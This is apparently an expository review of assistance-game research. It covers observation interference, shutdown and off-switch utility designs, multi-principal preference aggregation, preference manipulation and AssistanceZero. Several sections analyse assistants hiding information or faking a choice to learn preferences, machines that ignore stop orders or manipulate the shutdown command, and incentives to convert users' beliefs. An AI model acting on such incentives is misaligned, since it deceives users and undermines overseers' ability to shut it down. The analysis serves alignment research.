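If she can tell all three situations apart, she approves only in the first, and the payoff is 1/3. If she can tell only whether she is in the third, she approves in the other two, where the plan is worth 0.25 on average. The machine then responds to a good signal by asking her and to a bad one by switching itself off, which raises the payoff to 1/2, so a machine that could choose what she saw would show her less.

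### Why a helpful assistant might hide something

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, by Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, looks for such reasons. The paper defines an assistant as interfering if another available action would have given the human more information, with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

An assistant usually gains nothing by interfering with what the human sees. In one example, an assistant tries to install CUDA, software that lets programs use a graphics chip, on a remote computer. The installation works half the time. The computer doesn't report errors unless the assistant turns reporting on. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a report, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. If the assistant turns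 on reporting, she runs it only when it will work, and the expected payoff is 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the assistant has no information of its own, the human and the assistant always have an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere.

An assistant that knows something the human doesn't may need to interfere to pass it on. For example, a human asks for a list of the CUDA versions she can install, but she doesn't know which are compatible with her other software. The assistant knows, but all it can do is remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones, so that whatever she picks will work. If only one of four versions were compatible, a guess from the full list would have a one-in-four chance of working.

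The assistant no longer has this reason to interfere if it can tell her what it knows. Shortening the list also looks less sinister if she knows the assistant's policy, because the short list then shows her which versions are compatible, which the full list never did. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference when her knowledge of the assistant's policy is taken into account. They still expect the problem to matter in practice, because reading messages takes time and people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other.

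Hiding things also has a drawback when the human knows something the assistant doesn't. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number of every product the assistant leaves on display and tends to pick the product with the highest one. In one set of runs, the assistant sees the second number for only two products. We can calculate the expected payoffs for two extreme kinds of human.

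| Products the assistant hides | She picks at random | She always picks the highest number she sees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| The one it rates worst | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| All but its favourite | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The assistant should make the whole choice for someone who picks at random, even though it knows less about the products than she does. For someone who chooses well, it should hide one product and let her choose from the rest. Simulations with 30,000 trials per setting showed the same pattern between these extremes. They also showed that the assistant had more reason to hide products when it had more private information, and no reason when it had none.

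An assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers in a cluster. She cares a great deal whether a computer is built for graphics chips or for ordinary processors, and a little about who made the processor. The assistant knows neither preference, and it will later have to choose a computer for her. If both computers have ordinary processors, her choice will reveal only which maker she prefers. If the assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, it can learn from her choice which type of computer she prefers, which matters more to her.

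In the paper's example, the right maker is worth 1 now and the right type of computer is worth 10 later. If the assistant starts with even odds about both preferences, an honest display yields 1 + 5 = 6 on average. With the false one, she gets her preferred maker only half the time, but the assistant learns which type to choose, so the average is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

She could avoid the trick by using her choice as a code, for instance by picking the first computer if she prefers graphics machines, although neither computer is one. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible because she and the assistant would need to have agreed on the code. It would be more sensible for her to tell the assistant what she prefers, and Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant has no reason to interfere if the two can send each other messages freely. They defend the example by arguing that asking becomes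 tiresome when there are many decisions. But the assistant could then ask less often or ask more general questions, so this is hardly a reason to invent a choice.

The remaining reason is human error, which can arise even if neither player has private information. The human has to pick one of two settings for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which identifies only the better setting. She is noisily rational, with a reliability of 1.

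With the manual, she picks the better setting 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, for an average of 3.86. With the summary, she always treats the better setting as worth 4 and picks it 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93. If her reliability were below about 0.77, the manual would be better.

Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread. This is probably true, but the calculation doesn't include this effect. In their model, the summary helps only because it hides when a choice is unimportant, so the person choosing never becomes careless. The gain would disappear if she always picked the better setting.

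### Choosing between payoff and deference

A rule that the machine must always ask would lower the payoff in the file game from 1.75 to 1. Garber and colleagues advise designers to weigh deference against payoff for each use, rather than let machines avoid shutdown whenever the payoff is higher. The payoff function that best describes what a person acts to maximise may still omit some of what she cares about, so the policy with the highest payoff may not be the one she would want. They leave open how often situations like their examples occur in practice.

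Alice also has reason to be cautious because she can't observe Rob's motives, whereas in these games everyone knows that the machine shares the human's payoff. If Rob books a room without asking, it may know that the builders have finished, or it may be earning a commission. She will find out whether the room is quiet when she arrives, and after enough quiet rooms she might reasonably let Rob book without asking. She has no such record for decisions whose results she can't see or can't undo, so it is easier to justify accepting a lower payoff in return for a veto.

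Emmons and colleagues, whose assistants interfere only for the human's benefit, conclude that not all interference is bad. They note that AI assistants already search the web and return only a summary. They suggest that assistants could be open about when they interfere and let users override it. This would work well for the CUDA list. If the assistant said it had removed the incompatible versions, the user would learn more than she did from the full list. It would not work for the false choice between computers, because a user who overrode the interference would see two ordinary machines, and her choice would reveal only which maker she preferred.

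## Several people, and preferences that change or cannot be ranked

In the games so far, the machine has served one person, who can rank every option and whose preferences stay the same. A kitchen robot in a shared flat serves several people, who may disagree about dinner, change their tastes or be unable to choose between meals.

### One machine, several people

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to N people. Each person h has a private reward function R_h, and a welfare function W combines these into a single objective, R = W(R₁, …, R_N). The robot maximises R but doesn't know the individual rewards. Each person maximises only her own reward, so the players no longer share a payoff.

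Suppose three flatmates value three dinners as follows.

| | Curry | Pasta | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Ben | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Cleo | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Lowest | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 |

If W is the sum, the robot should cook soup. If W is the reward of whoever does worst, it should cook curry.

Suppose the robot asks people for their numbers and maximises the sum. Ana can claim that curry is worth 1 to her and the other dinners nothing. The sums become 1.5 for curry, 0.5 for pasta and 1.0 for soup, so the robot cooks curry and Ana gets 0.50 instead of 0.05. Ben and Cleo can exaggerate too. If all three do, every dinner has a sum of 1, and the robot has learned only their favourites. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* shows that a person who has the machine to herself has no such reason to lie, because the machine is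 already maximising her payoff.

People can also exaggerate through their behaviour. If a robot sets the heating to the average of what two people choose, and one chooses 18 degrees, someone who wants 22 can get it by choosing 26. Fickinger and colleagues showed the same problem in a standard form of IRL, using a simulated grid world. Two people each gave one demonstration, and the robot fitted a single reward function to both. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when their tastes were similar, but when the first person cared only about something the second didn't value, the second did better by taking a path that misrepresented her tastes.

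A voting theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 limits what a cleverer robot could do about this. Fickinger and colleagues call a method straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. They apply the theorem to the case where people care little about their demonstrations compared with what the robot does afterwards. In that case, a straightforward method without randomness must either allow just two outcomes or let one person decide. A majority vote between two dinners is straightforward, because voting against your favourite can only help the other one. With three dinners, your best vote can depend on how others vote, because a vote for your favourite may be wasted when it could have helped your second choice win. Straightforward methods that use randomness are only mixtures of similarly limited methods.

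### When lying has a price

Gibbard's theorem stops applying if people have to live with the choices they make while the robot watches. Fickinger and colleagues study this in a "bandit apprentice" game, named after the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice among slot machines. In the flat, each person chooses dinner several times and eats what she chose. The robot sees the choices but not how much anyone enjoyed them. It counts each person's most frequent choice as her vote, then cooks the dinner with the most votes, breaking ties at random.

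Suppose Ben votes for pasta and Cleo for soup. If Ana honestly votes for curry, there is a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for pasta, it wins, and she gets 0.45. Lying gains her 0.117 when the robot cooks, but she loses 0.05 each time she chooses pasta instead of curry. With one trial dinner each, she should lie. With three, she has to lie twice and loses 0.10, so lying is still better. With five, she has to lie three times and loses 0.15, so honesty is better.

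The general result works the same way. If nobody's favourite is worth more than C, and everyone's favourite beats her other options by more than ε, then nobody gains by misstating her favourite once each person has made more than 2C/ε choices. To change her vote, a person would have to choose against her taste at least half the time, and she would lose more than C, the most she could gain. For Ana, the bound is 20 dinners, which is more than the five she needs because it is based on the largest possible gain from lying.

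Even one trial dinner reduces the temptation. If people only announce a favourite, and the other two split their votes between someone's second and third choices, she gains by lying whenever her second choice is worth more than 1/3. If every way of dividing a total of 1 among three dinners is equally likely, this is true of a third of people. If she also has to eat one dinner of her choice, she gains only when twice the value of her second choice exceeds the value of her favourite plus 1/3, which is true of a ninth. (The paper gives one ninth as the share who could gain by lying in an announcement but not in a demonstration. By this calculation, it is two ninths.)

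These figures assume that the robot cooks once. If it cooks the winning dinner 100 times, Ana's gain from lying rises to 11.7, and honesty becomes her better choice only if there are more than 460 trial dinners. The protection against lying is therefore weakest when the robot does most of the work, which is usually why people want one. In a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) call a game "collegial" when people earn enough of the rewards through their own actions, and show that people's work then reveals their preferences. This result fits a team that shares its tasks with a robot better than a household that hands them over.

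Even if everyone is honest, the robot may not learn what is best for the group. A robot that serves one perfectly rational person can watch her choose once and copy her. With several people, it learns each person's favourite but not how much they like the alternatives. The flatmates' honest votes are tied, so the robot can't tell that soup has the highest total value for the group. Fickinger and colleagues prove that in some such cases the loss grows in proportion to the length of the game.

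To learn more, they have the robot carry out a person's choice only if she hasn't chosen it before, so her successive choices reveal a ranking. They prove that with M options, the best possible total is at most on the order of √(M log M) times this robot's total. But the three flatmates' rankings don't determine which meal is best for the group, because two of them prefer curry to pasta, two prefer pasta to soup, and two prefer soup to curry.

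### How to weigh people against each other

The table also includes an implicit decision about how much each person counts, because everyone's numbers add up to 1, as Fickinger and colleagues assume. If Cleo cares ten times as much about food as the others do, her numbers don't show it. But if the robot lets people's totals differ, anyone can gain influence by claiming strong feelings.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell starts by giving everyone's preferences equal weight. He worries that a machine that serves only its owner would help her at other people's expense. But he also imagines a household robot that leaves its owner to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need its help more. Few people would buy such a robot, so some favouritism towards the owner seems unavoidable in a commercial product, and the assistance game doesn't determine how much.

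In *Social Choice for AI Alignment* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, including Russell, argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' views into a decision. Developers can learn from results such as Gibbard's theorem which combinations of desirable properties are impossible. Somebody still has to decide which properties to give up and whose views to include.

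### When the machine can change what people want

One person's preferences can conflict over time. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a woman who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. An assistant that maximises her future satisfaction might do better to soothe her worries about her health than to keep encouraging her to eat well. She may end up truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

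The paper, which Russell co-wrote, models this as a dynamic reward Markov decision process. θ stays fixed in an assistance game, but here it can change at every step, and it covers anything that affects how someone evaluates what happens, including beliefs and emotions. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of each new state of the world *and* each new θ after the machine takes action a. The same event can therefore have a different reward depending on which θ is used to evaluate it.

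In the main example, a machine can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob rates being shown them at −100 before he believes them and at 100 afterwards. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 and the machine acts ten times. Showing him conspiracy theories every time is worth −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 if each step is scored by his rating at the time, −1,000 if every step is scored by his original rating, and 1,000 if every step is scored by his final rating.

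An off switch doesn't solve this. If the machine asks first, Bob refuses and the total is 0. A machine that scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time gains 800 by not asking, so it treats his refusal as a mistake. Once Bob is a believer, he doesn't want to switch the machine off.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might choose.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
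|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person at each step | rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | the person at the end | ignores objections from everyone she was before |
| Initial reward | the person at the start | can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | the person she would have become without the machine | gives up on helping her do better than that |
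| Constrained real-time reward | the person at each step, with no influence on how she develops | often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | the person now, one step ahead | plans badly and can still influence her |
| Privileged reward | a version of her that the designers consider right | designers have to know which version that is |
| ParetoUD | every person she could become | often permits only doing nothing |

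A machine that uses the initial reward has no direct incentive to give people new preferences, but if Bob starts out as a believer, it will keep him one and restore his belief if he loses it by chance. It can also change people's preferences as a side effect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but will hate it if he becomes one. The machine pushes him into poetry because that is what he wanted at the start, and he rates every later step at −10. The machine would do the same if it used the preferences he would have had without it, because he would then never have become a poet and would still want to be one.

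Designers could instead limit how far ahead the machine plans. Under real-time reward, converting Bob increases the reward only from the third step, so a machine that looks one step ahead leaves him alone. But that machine would also show people clickbait, which gets more clicks now but makes them trust its recommendations less. A machine with a longer horizon would take this loss into account, but it would also have time for slower kinds of persuasion. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple class of cases where one action can change someone permanently. They prove that if the changed person would be easier to please on average, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to make the change, because the loss from making it happens once and the gain continues.

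ParetoUD (the letters stand for "unambiguous desirability") is their own proposal. A policy π is allowed only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as someone with that θ would rate it. Among the allowed policies, the machine picks one that it can't improve for one θ without making it worse for another. If Bob would welcome a tidier inbox whether or not he believed in conspiracies, the machine may tidy it. It may not convert him, because the original Bob objects.

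The rule protects Bob from manipulation, but "every reachable θ" includes preferences he would have only if the machine manipulated him. If Bob asked for help checking a dubious claim, a hypothetical Bob who had come to believe it could object, and the machine would have to do nothing.

Some influence is acceptable, but the mathematics can't distinguish it from the bad kind. Suppose a machine persuades a reluctant child to practise the piano, and the child comes to love it. The rewards could be the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would approve. Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine knows every reward function and exactly how its actions change people, so the difficulty doesn't come from uncertainty about θ. A machine therefore can't remove it just by learning more about what people want at each moment. Their model doesn't separately represent how Bob feels about being persuaded.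 Learning this might help, but persuasion can change those feelings too.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem. That optimism is reasonable when the helper is a friend, who influences a few people and has to live with the results. A recommendation system makes the same trade-off for millions of people, and its owners may profit from the changes in their preferences.

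### Preferences that cannot be ranked

A person may be unable to say which of two options she prefers, even when nobody influences her. Suppose Rob offers Alice two hotels, and she cares about both rest and time with her sister.

| | Rest | Time with her sister |
|---|---|---|
| Seaside hotel | 9 | 3 |
| Hotel near her sister | 4 | 7 |

Each hotel is better in one respect, and Alice can't say which matters more. This is different from finding them equally good, because then a free breakfast at the seaside hotel would settle the choice. Alice would still be torn. Philosophers call such options incomparable, and they call preferences incomplete when some pairs of options are left unranked.

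*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows what can happen if Rob makes her choose anyway. Alice weighs rest against her sister, but the weight she gives to rest varies a little from one occasion to the next. The probability that she picks the seaside is then approximately

Φ( [t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂] / (τ |d₁ − d₂|) ), with τ² = t(1 − t)/s

Here d₁ and d₂ are the seaside hotel's advantages in rest and in time with her sister, t is her average weight on rest, and s measures how steady that weight is. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. With d₁ = 5, d₂ = −4, t = ½ and s = 25, she picks the seaside hotel about 71% of the time. If it were better in both respects, she would always pick it.

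Alice contradicts herself about hotels, so to Rob she looks like someone who makes mistakes, although she has made no error he could correct. By the earlier theorem, a machine that is certain of what a fallible person wants never does best by deferring to her. Rob could therefore take her indecision as a reason to decide for her. The paper criticizes the comparisons used to train language models on the same grounds, since the people who make them usually have to choose one option over the other.

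The proposed remedy lets Alice answer that she can't choose. Rob then learns two utility functions and treats one option as better than another only if it does at least as well on both and better on one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove that, with this change, no option is better in this sense than deferring to Alice if she is rational, even when Rob is certain of her utilities.

"Never dominated" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. If Alice's usual hotel is the one near her sister, booking the seaside without asking isn't dominated either. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon say that in such cases the machine stays undecided and takes no action. They also say that their results hold only where one option is strictly better, so the results don't cover the hotels that Alice finds hardest to compare. For those hotels, designers would have to add a rule that an undecided machine asks her.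 That seems sensible, but it doesn't follow from maximising what Alice wants.

### Putting the off switch first

The same paper proposes another departure from ordinary utility for the shutdown problem. A human tells the machine whether she wants it on or off, and the machine then chooses both a task and whether to be on or off. It must never block a shutdown she has ordered or cause one she hasn't. Preferences about the task must also be independent of preferences about being on or off. If the set of options is finite and ranked consistently, this independence means that the utility is the sum of one part for being on or off and another for the task.

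As with the earlier shutdown button, no fixed value for being off can meet both requirements. The value has to depend on what the machine was told to do, for instance through a bonus for obeying.

Suppose the bonus is 50 and each task is worth 10. With three tasks left, a machine told to stop would gain 30 by carrying on but lose the bonus of 50, so it stops. With six tasks left, it would gain 60, so it carries on. A larger bonus only raises the number of remaining tasks at which the machine ignores the order. An infinite bonus would prevent this, but the machine could no longer tell good tasks from bad ones, because infinity plus 10 is no more than infinity plus 1.

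Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon therefore use a lexicographic utility, which works like alphabetical order. The machine first compares options by whether they obey the command, and considers the task only to break ties. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no number of small gains on the task can add up to the value of obeying. The title presents them as a requirement for safety, but they are necessary only if the total value of the tasks has no upper limit. If there is a limit, a large enough bonus for obeying is sufficient.

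Putting obedience first has an advantage over relying on uncertainty to make a machine defer. Carey's faulty machine ignored its stop button because it overvalued a disastrous action. Under this priority, no value the machine placed on its task, however mistaken, could outweigh an order to stop. The designers would have to build the priority in rather than have the machine learn it, since a machine trained on examples that omit the order to stop would learn to prefer whichever state, on or off, was more common in them.

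The theorem also takes the command as given. If shutting down leaves the task unfinished, the machine still prefers to be told to carry on, so it could gain by influencing the command before it comes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon acknowledge that a machine planning over time might accept a loss now to manipulate the button later. Strict priority also causes trouble under uncertainty, because a machine told to stay on would refuse any task that made an accidental power cut even slightly more likely. The three authors notice the same problem with a rule against killing, which would stop a robot from ever driving a car, but argue that a command to shut down is clearer and easier to plan for.

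### Whether preferences are the right target

All these repairs still aim to satisfy preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, disputes that aim. It argues that preferences summarise human values poorly because they leave out the reasons behind people's choices, and that a single utility function can't represent values that have no common scale. It also argues that rational people need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. The paper proposes that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role, such as that of a general assistant, and that everyone the system affects should have a part in negotiating those standards.

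For example, suppose Alice wants Rob to get her a room by making a false complaint about another guest. A machine that served only Alice's preferences would have no reason to refuse, and one that served everyone's would first have to weigh her gain against the guest's loss. A good travel agent would refuse without this calculation, because the role rules it out.

Defenders of assistance games can answer part of this. Russell's definition of preferences covers everything a person cares about, so it includes honesty if Alice values honesty. Vectors of utilities can represent values with no common scale. The mathematics also allows θ to describe something other than a desire, such as what a good travel agent should do, and a machine unsure of that standard would still have a reason to ask. But Alice may not be the right person to ask. Her veto is reliable in the off-switch game because she knows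 θ, whereas a standard that many people negotiated could conflict with what she orders or refuses.

Defenders have a weaker answer to the question of which preferences should count. A machine that ignored Bob's enthusiasm for conspiracy theories because another machine had produced it would be applying a standard of legitimate persuasion. It can't derive that standard from evidence about what Bob wanted before and after his conversion, because he was sincere both times.

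## Solving assistance games at scale, and how today's training compares

A kitchen robot that knew whose preferences should count would still have to work out what to do. Its plan has to take into account its beliefs about the meal the human wants, as well as the ingredients, because anything she does may change those beliefs. A complete plan therefore needs a response to each of her possible actions, then a response to whatever she does after that. If she and the robot have four actions each, the robot has 4 possible plans that last one step, 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 that last two and about 4.4 trillion that last three.

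### An exponential saving

Standard POMDP methods work backwards from the last step and discard plans that can't be best. But they require a model of the human's behavior, and in an assistance game her best action depends on how the robot will respond to it. Reducing the game to a single coordinator's problem handles this by including every rule she might follow, and the number of those rules is exponential.

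Malik and colleagues found in 2018 that this search is unnecessary. When the calculation reaches a given step, it already contains the robot's later response to each of her actions. She knows θ, so the program can compare what her actions would lead to and pick the best one:

V(σ, s) = R(s) + γ · max Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · V(σ′, s′)

Here σ is the robot's plan, aᴿ is its first action, and s combines the state of the kitchen with the meal she wants. The maximum is over her actions aᴴ, the sum is over the next states s′, and σ′ is the part of the plan the robot follows after seeing aᴴ. With ten possible meals, the program compares four actions for each meal instead of going through about a million (4¹⁰) rules. The shortcut never discards the best plan. It also works for a human who makes mistakes, if the program replaces the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she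 is to take each one.

With two ingredients, the exact calculation took this long:

| Possible meals | Standard method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding a third ingredient raised the modified method's time to five seconds, while the standard method failed to finish in two hours. One game that Malik and colleagues solved had about 10 billion states, but still only a handful of possible meals.

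In these solutions, the human's actions teach the robot which meal she wants. Suppose the robot starts with meat, which both the sandwich and the soup need. The human prepares tomatoes at the same time if she wants soup, and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing loses no time, because the sandwich's three portions take the pair two steps anyway. In simulation, pairs that played the optimal solution always made the right meal, while pairs in which the robot relied on plain IRL got it wrong up to half the time. When the human taught, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time, even if she made mistakes. When she ignored the robot, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and 40% if she wasn't.

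### Building houses in Minecraft

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley studied a much larger game in *AssistanceZero*. A human and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, and only the human sees the blueprint. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. A player has more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. The assistant can treat some blueprints as more likely than others, because they come from houses that people built, and houses have walls and roofs.

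Both players get a reward of 1 for each block correctly placed or removed, and −1 for each mistake. (The printed formula has the sign reversed.) Placing a block therefore raises the expected reward only if the assistant is more than 50% sure that the block is correct.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error without predicting what will happen. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong, and the reward also varied with the human's actions, so the clearest lesson was that building loses points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little. But Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this is no longer an assistance game, and that it could give the assistant a reason to stop the human from building so that it can place the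 blocks itself.

Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a tree search, which simulates sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates how good a position is. The search also requires the result and reward of each move, and in Minecraft both depend on a blueprint that the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero's network therefore also predicts the human's next action and the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house.

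At each step of the search, the program tries an assistant action, draws a human action from the network's prediction, and averages the reward over the possible blocks. If the network predicts an 80% chance that an empty location should hold stone, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. After each batch of games, the program trains the network to suggest the moves the search found to be best and to predict the actual blueprints and human actions more accurately. The simulator stores each blueprint, so the program can use it for training even though the assistant must act without it.

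In 1,000 test games with unfamiliar houses and a simulated human trained to imitate people, the assistants performed as follows. (The human's actions include only placing and breaking blocks.)

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Assistant's share of the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO after extensive tuning | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

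The assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues removed the search after training and let the network choose each action directly. But a network they trained without memory of earlier steps gave no measurable help. This fits the theory, since the human's past actions are the evidence about θ.

### Choosing a model of the human

The assistant also needs a realistic simulated human to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight candidates with recordings of real players. Two were trained by reinforcement learning to build as efficiently as possible, and three were trained to imitate 18 recorded games by five people. The other three used a method called piKL, which runs a tree search but favours moves that are likely under an imitation model.

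| Builder, working alone | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 42% | 95% |
| Efficient builder (AlphaZero) | 97% | 100% |
| Imitator (all recordings) | 17% | 71% |
| piKL (all recordings) | 44% | 91% |

The efficient builders worked far faster than people and predicted their actions badly. The imitators predicted people's actions well but built more slowly than people, probably because their small errors accumulated. The piKL builders predicted nearly as well as the imitators and worked at about a human pace. Assistants trained with piKL builders generally did best when paired with other simulated humans, and those trained with efficient builders did worst. The usual assumption that people are rational or noisily rational therefore produced worse assistants here, even though everyone's goal was a known blueprint.

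Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their assistant with two whose training imitated that of language models. The first learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. The second received further training on recordings of an expert human assistant, a step called supervised fine-tuning. With a piKL builder, the first built 2.3% of the house and the second 2.9%, compared with 26% for AssistanceZero, which saved the builder about 65 of 245 actions. However, the expert appeared in only nine recorded games, and neither of the two imitation-trained assistants received a reward for correct blocks.

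The study with real people had 16 participants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and a participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

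This shows that a machine can learn to act well under uncertainty about an enormous number of goals. But a blueprint is an unusually convenient goal because it is complete, it doesn't change, and the player can look at it whenever she likes. The assistant also learned what houses look like from a collection similar to the one in the test, so the experiment doesn't show how it would act with someone who wanted to build something other than a house.

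### A guarantee for repeated games

AssistanceZero comes with no proof that it finds a good pair of policies. Nivasini Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, including Russell, prove such a result for a simpler game in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026). In each round the human sees her current preference and acts once, the assistant responds once, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike the machine in the original game, this assistant sees the reward.

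The best joint plan is hard to find even for one planner who controls both players. With four actions each and ten possible preferences, there are 4¹⁰ × 4⁴ joint plans, or about 268 million. The guarantee therefore compares the pair with a fraction α of the best plan's total:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed joint plan) − (total reward of the pair)

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues achieve α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, and prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Over T rounds the regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, but cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the regret grows only with the square root of T, and the same reduction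 takes 100 times as many rounds.

In this method, the human's algorithm repeatedly calculates a good joint plan from all her past preferences but rarely switches to a new one. The assistant's algorithm learns by trial and error which response to each of her actions works best, and it adapts fast enough to catch up after she switches plans. Any learning algorithm that tracks changes well enough can fill the assistant's role. The human's role is less realistic, because few people will run an optimisation algorithm to decide how to make a request.

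A guarantee of 63% can also be weak. In the office-supplies game, the best pair earns about 69.3 on average, so the guarantee is only about 43.8. A robot that ignored the human and always made 50 of each item would earn more than 50. The algorithms may do much better than their guarantee in practice, but this would need to be tested.

### Language models that decide whether to ask

A request to a language model is often incomplete, and asking about it takes the user's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats this as an assistance game. θ is a plain-language description of what the user means, and the actions include questions, answers and corrections. The reward is the value of the result minus the effort of reading and writing messages.

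REVOIR does not change the language model's weights. The model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, updates the scores, and estimates how much that answer would improve its next action. It asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble of asking.

Suppose Alice asks Rob to book a room in Cambridge, and Rob is 70% sure she means Cambridge, England. The right booking is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and a question or a correction reduces the total by 0.1.

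| | Expected value of booking at once | Expected value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| The booking is final | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Alice can correct it | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97 | 0.9 |
| Alice can correct it, but cancelling loses another 0.4 | 0.97 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.85 | 0.9 |

If a mistake is easy to undo, Rob should book first and let Alice object. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found this pattern when testing ambiguous factual questions. REVOIR asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct its answers. Even with the corrections added, the total was lower than the number of questions it asked when users couldn't correct it. The other methods needed more clarification in total.

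In a second test, an assistant planned cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given a few examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% of unfamiliar users' preferences. A model trained specially for the task satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. All the users were simulated. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question whose main benefit is to make the next one useful. It also depends on the model's list of possible meanings. If Alice means the Cambridge in Ontario and the list leaves it out, the calculation can't take that possibility into account when deciding whether to recommend a question.

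Developers can instead train a model to ask better questions. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) did this for image-generation requests in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as a short request. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of the missing details it recovered.

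When allowed one question per missing detail, the original model, Qwen3-8B, recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. Without questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses. In a study with 76 people, the trained model's descriptions gained about twice as much similarity to the reference as the original model's, although people answered an average of 2.8 questions per image instead of 4.9. The trained model's questions and people's answers to them were longer, but a round still took about a minute and a half less.

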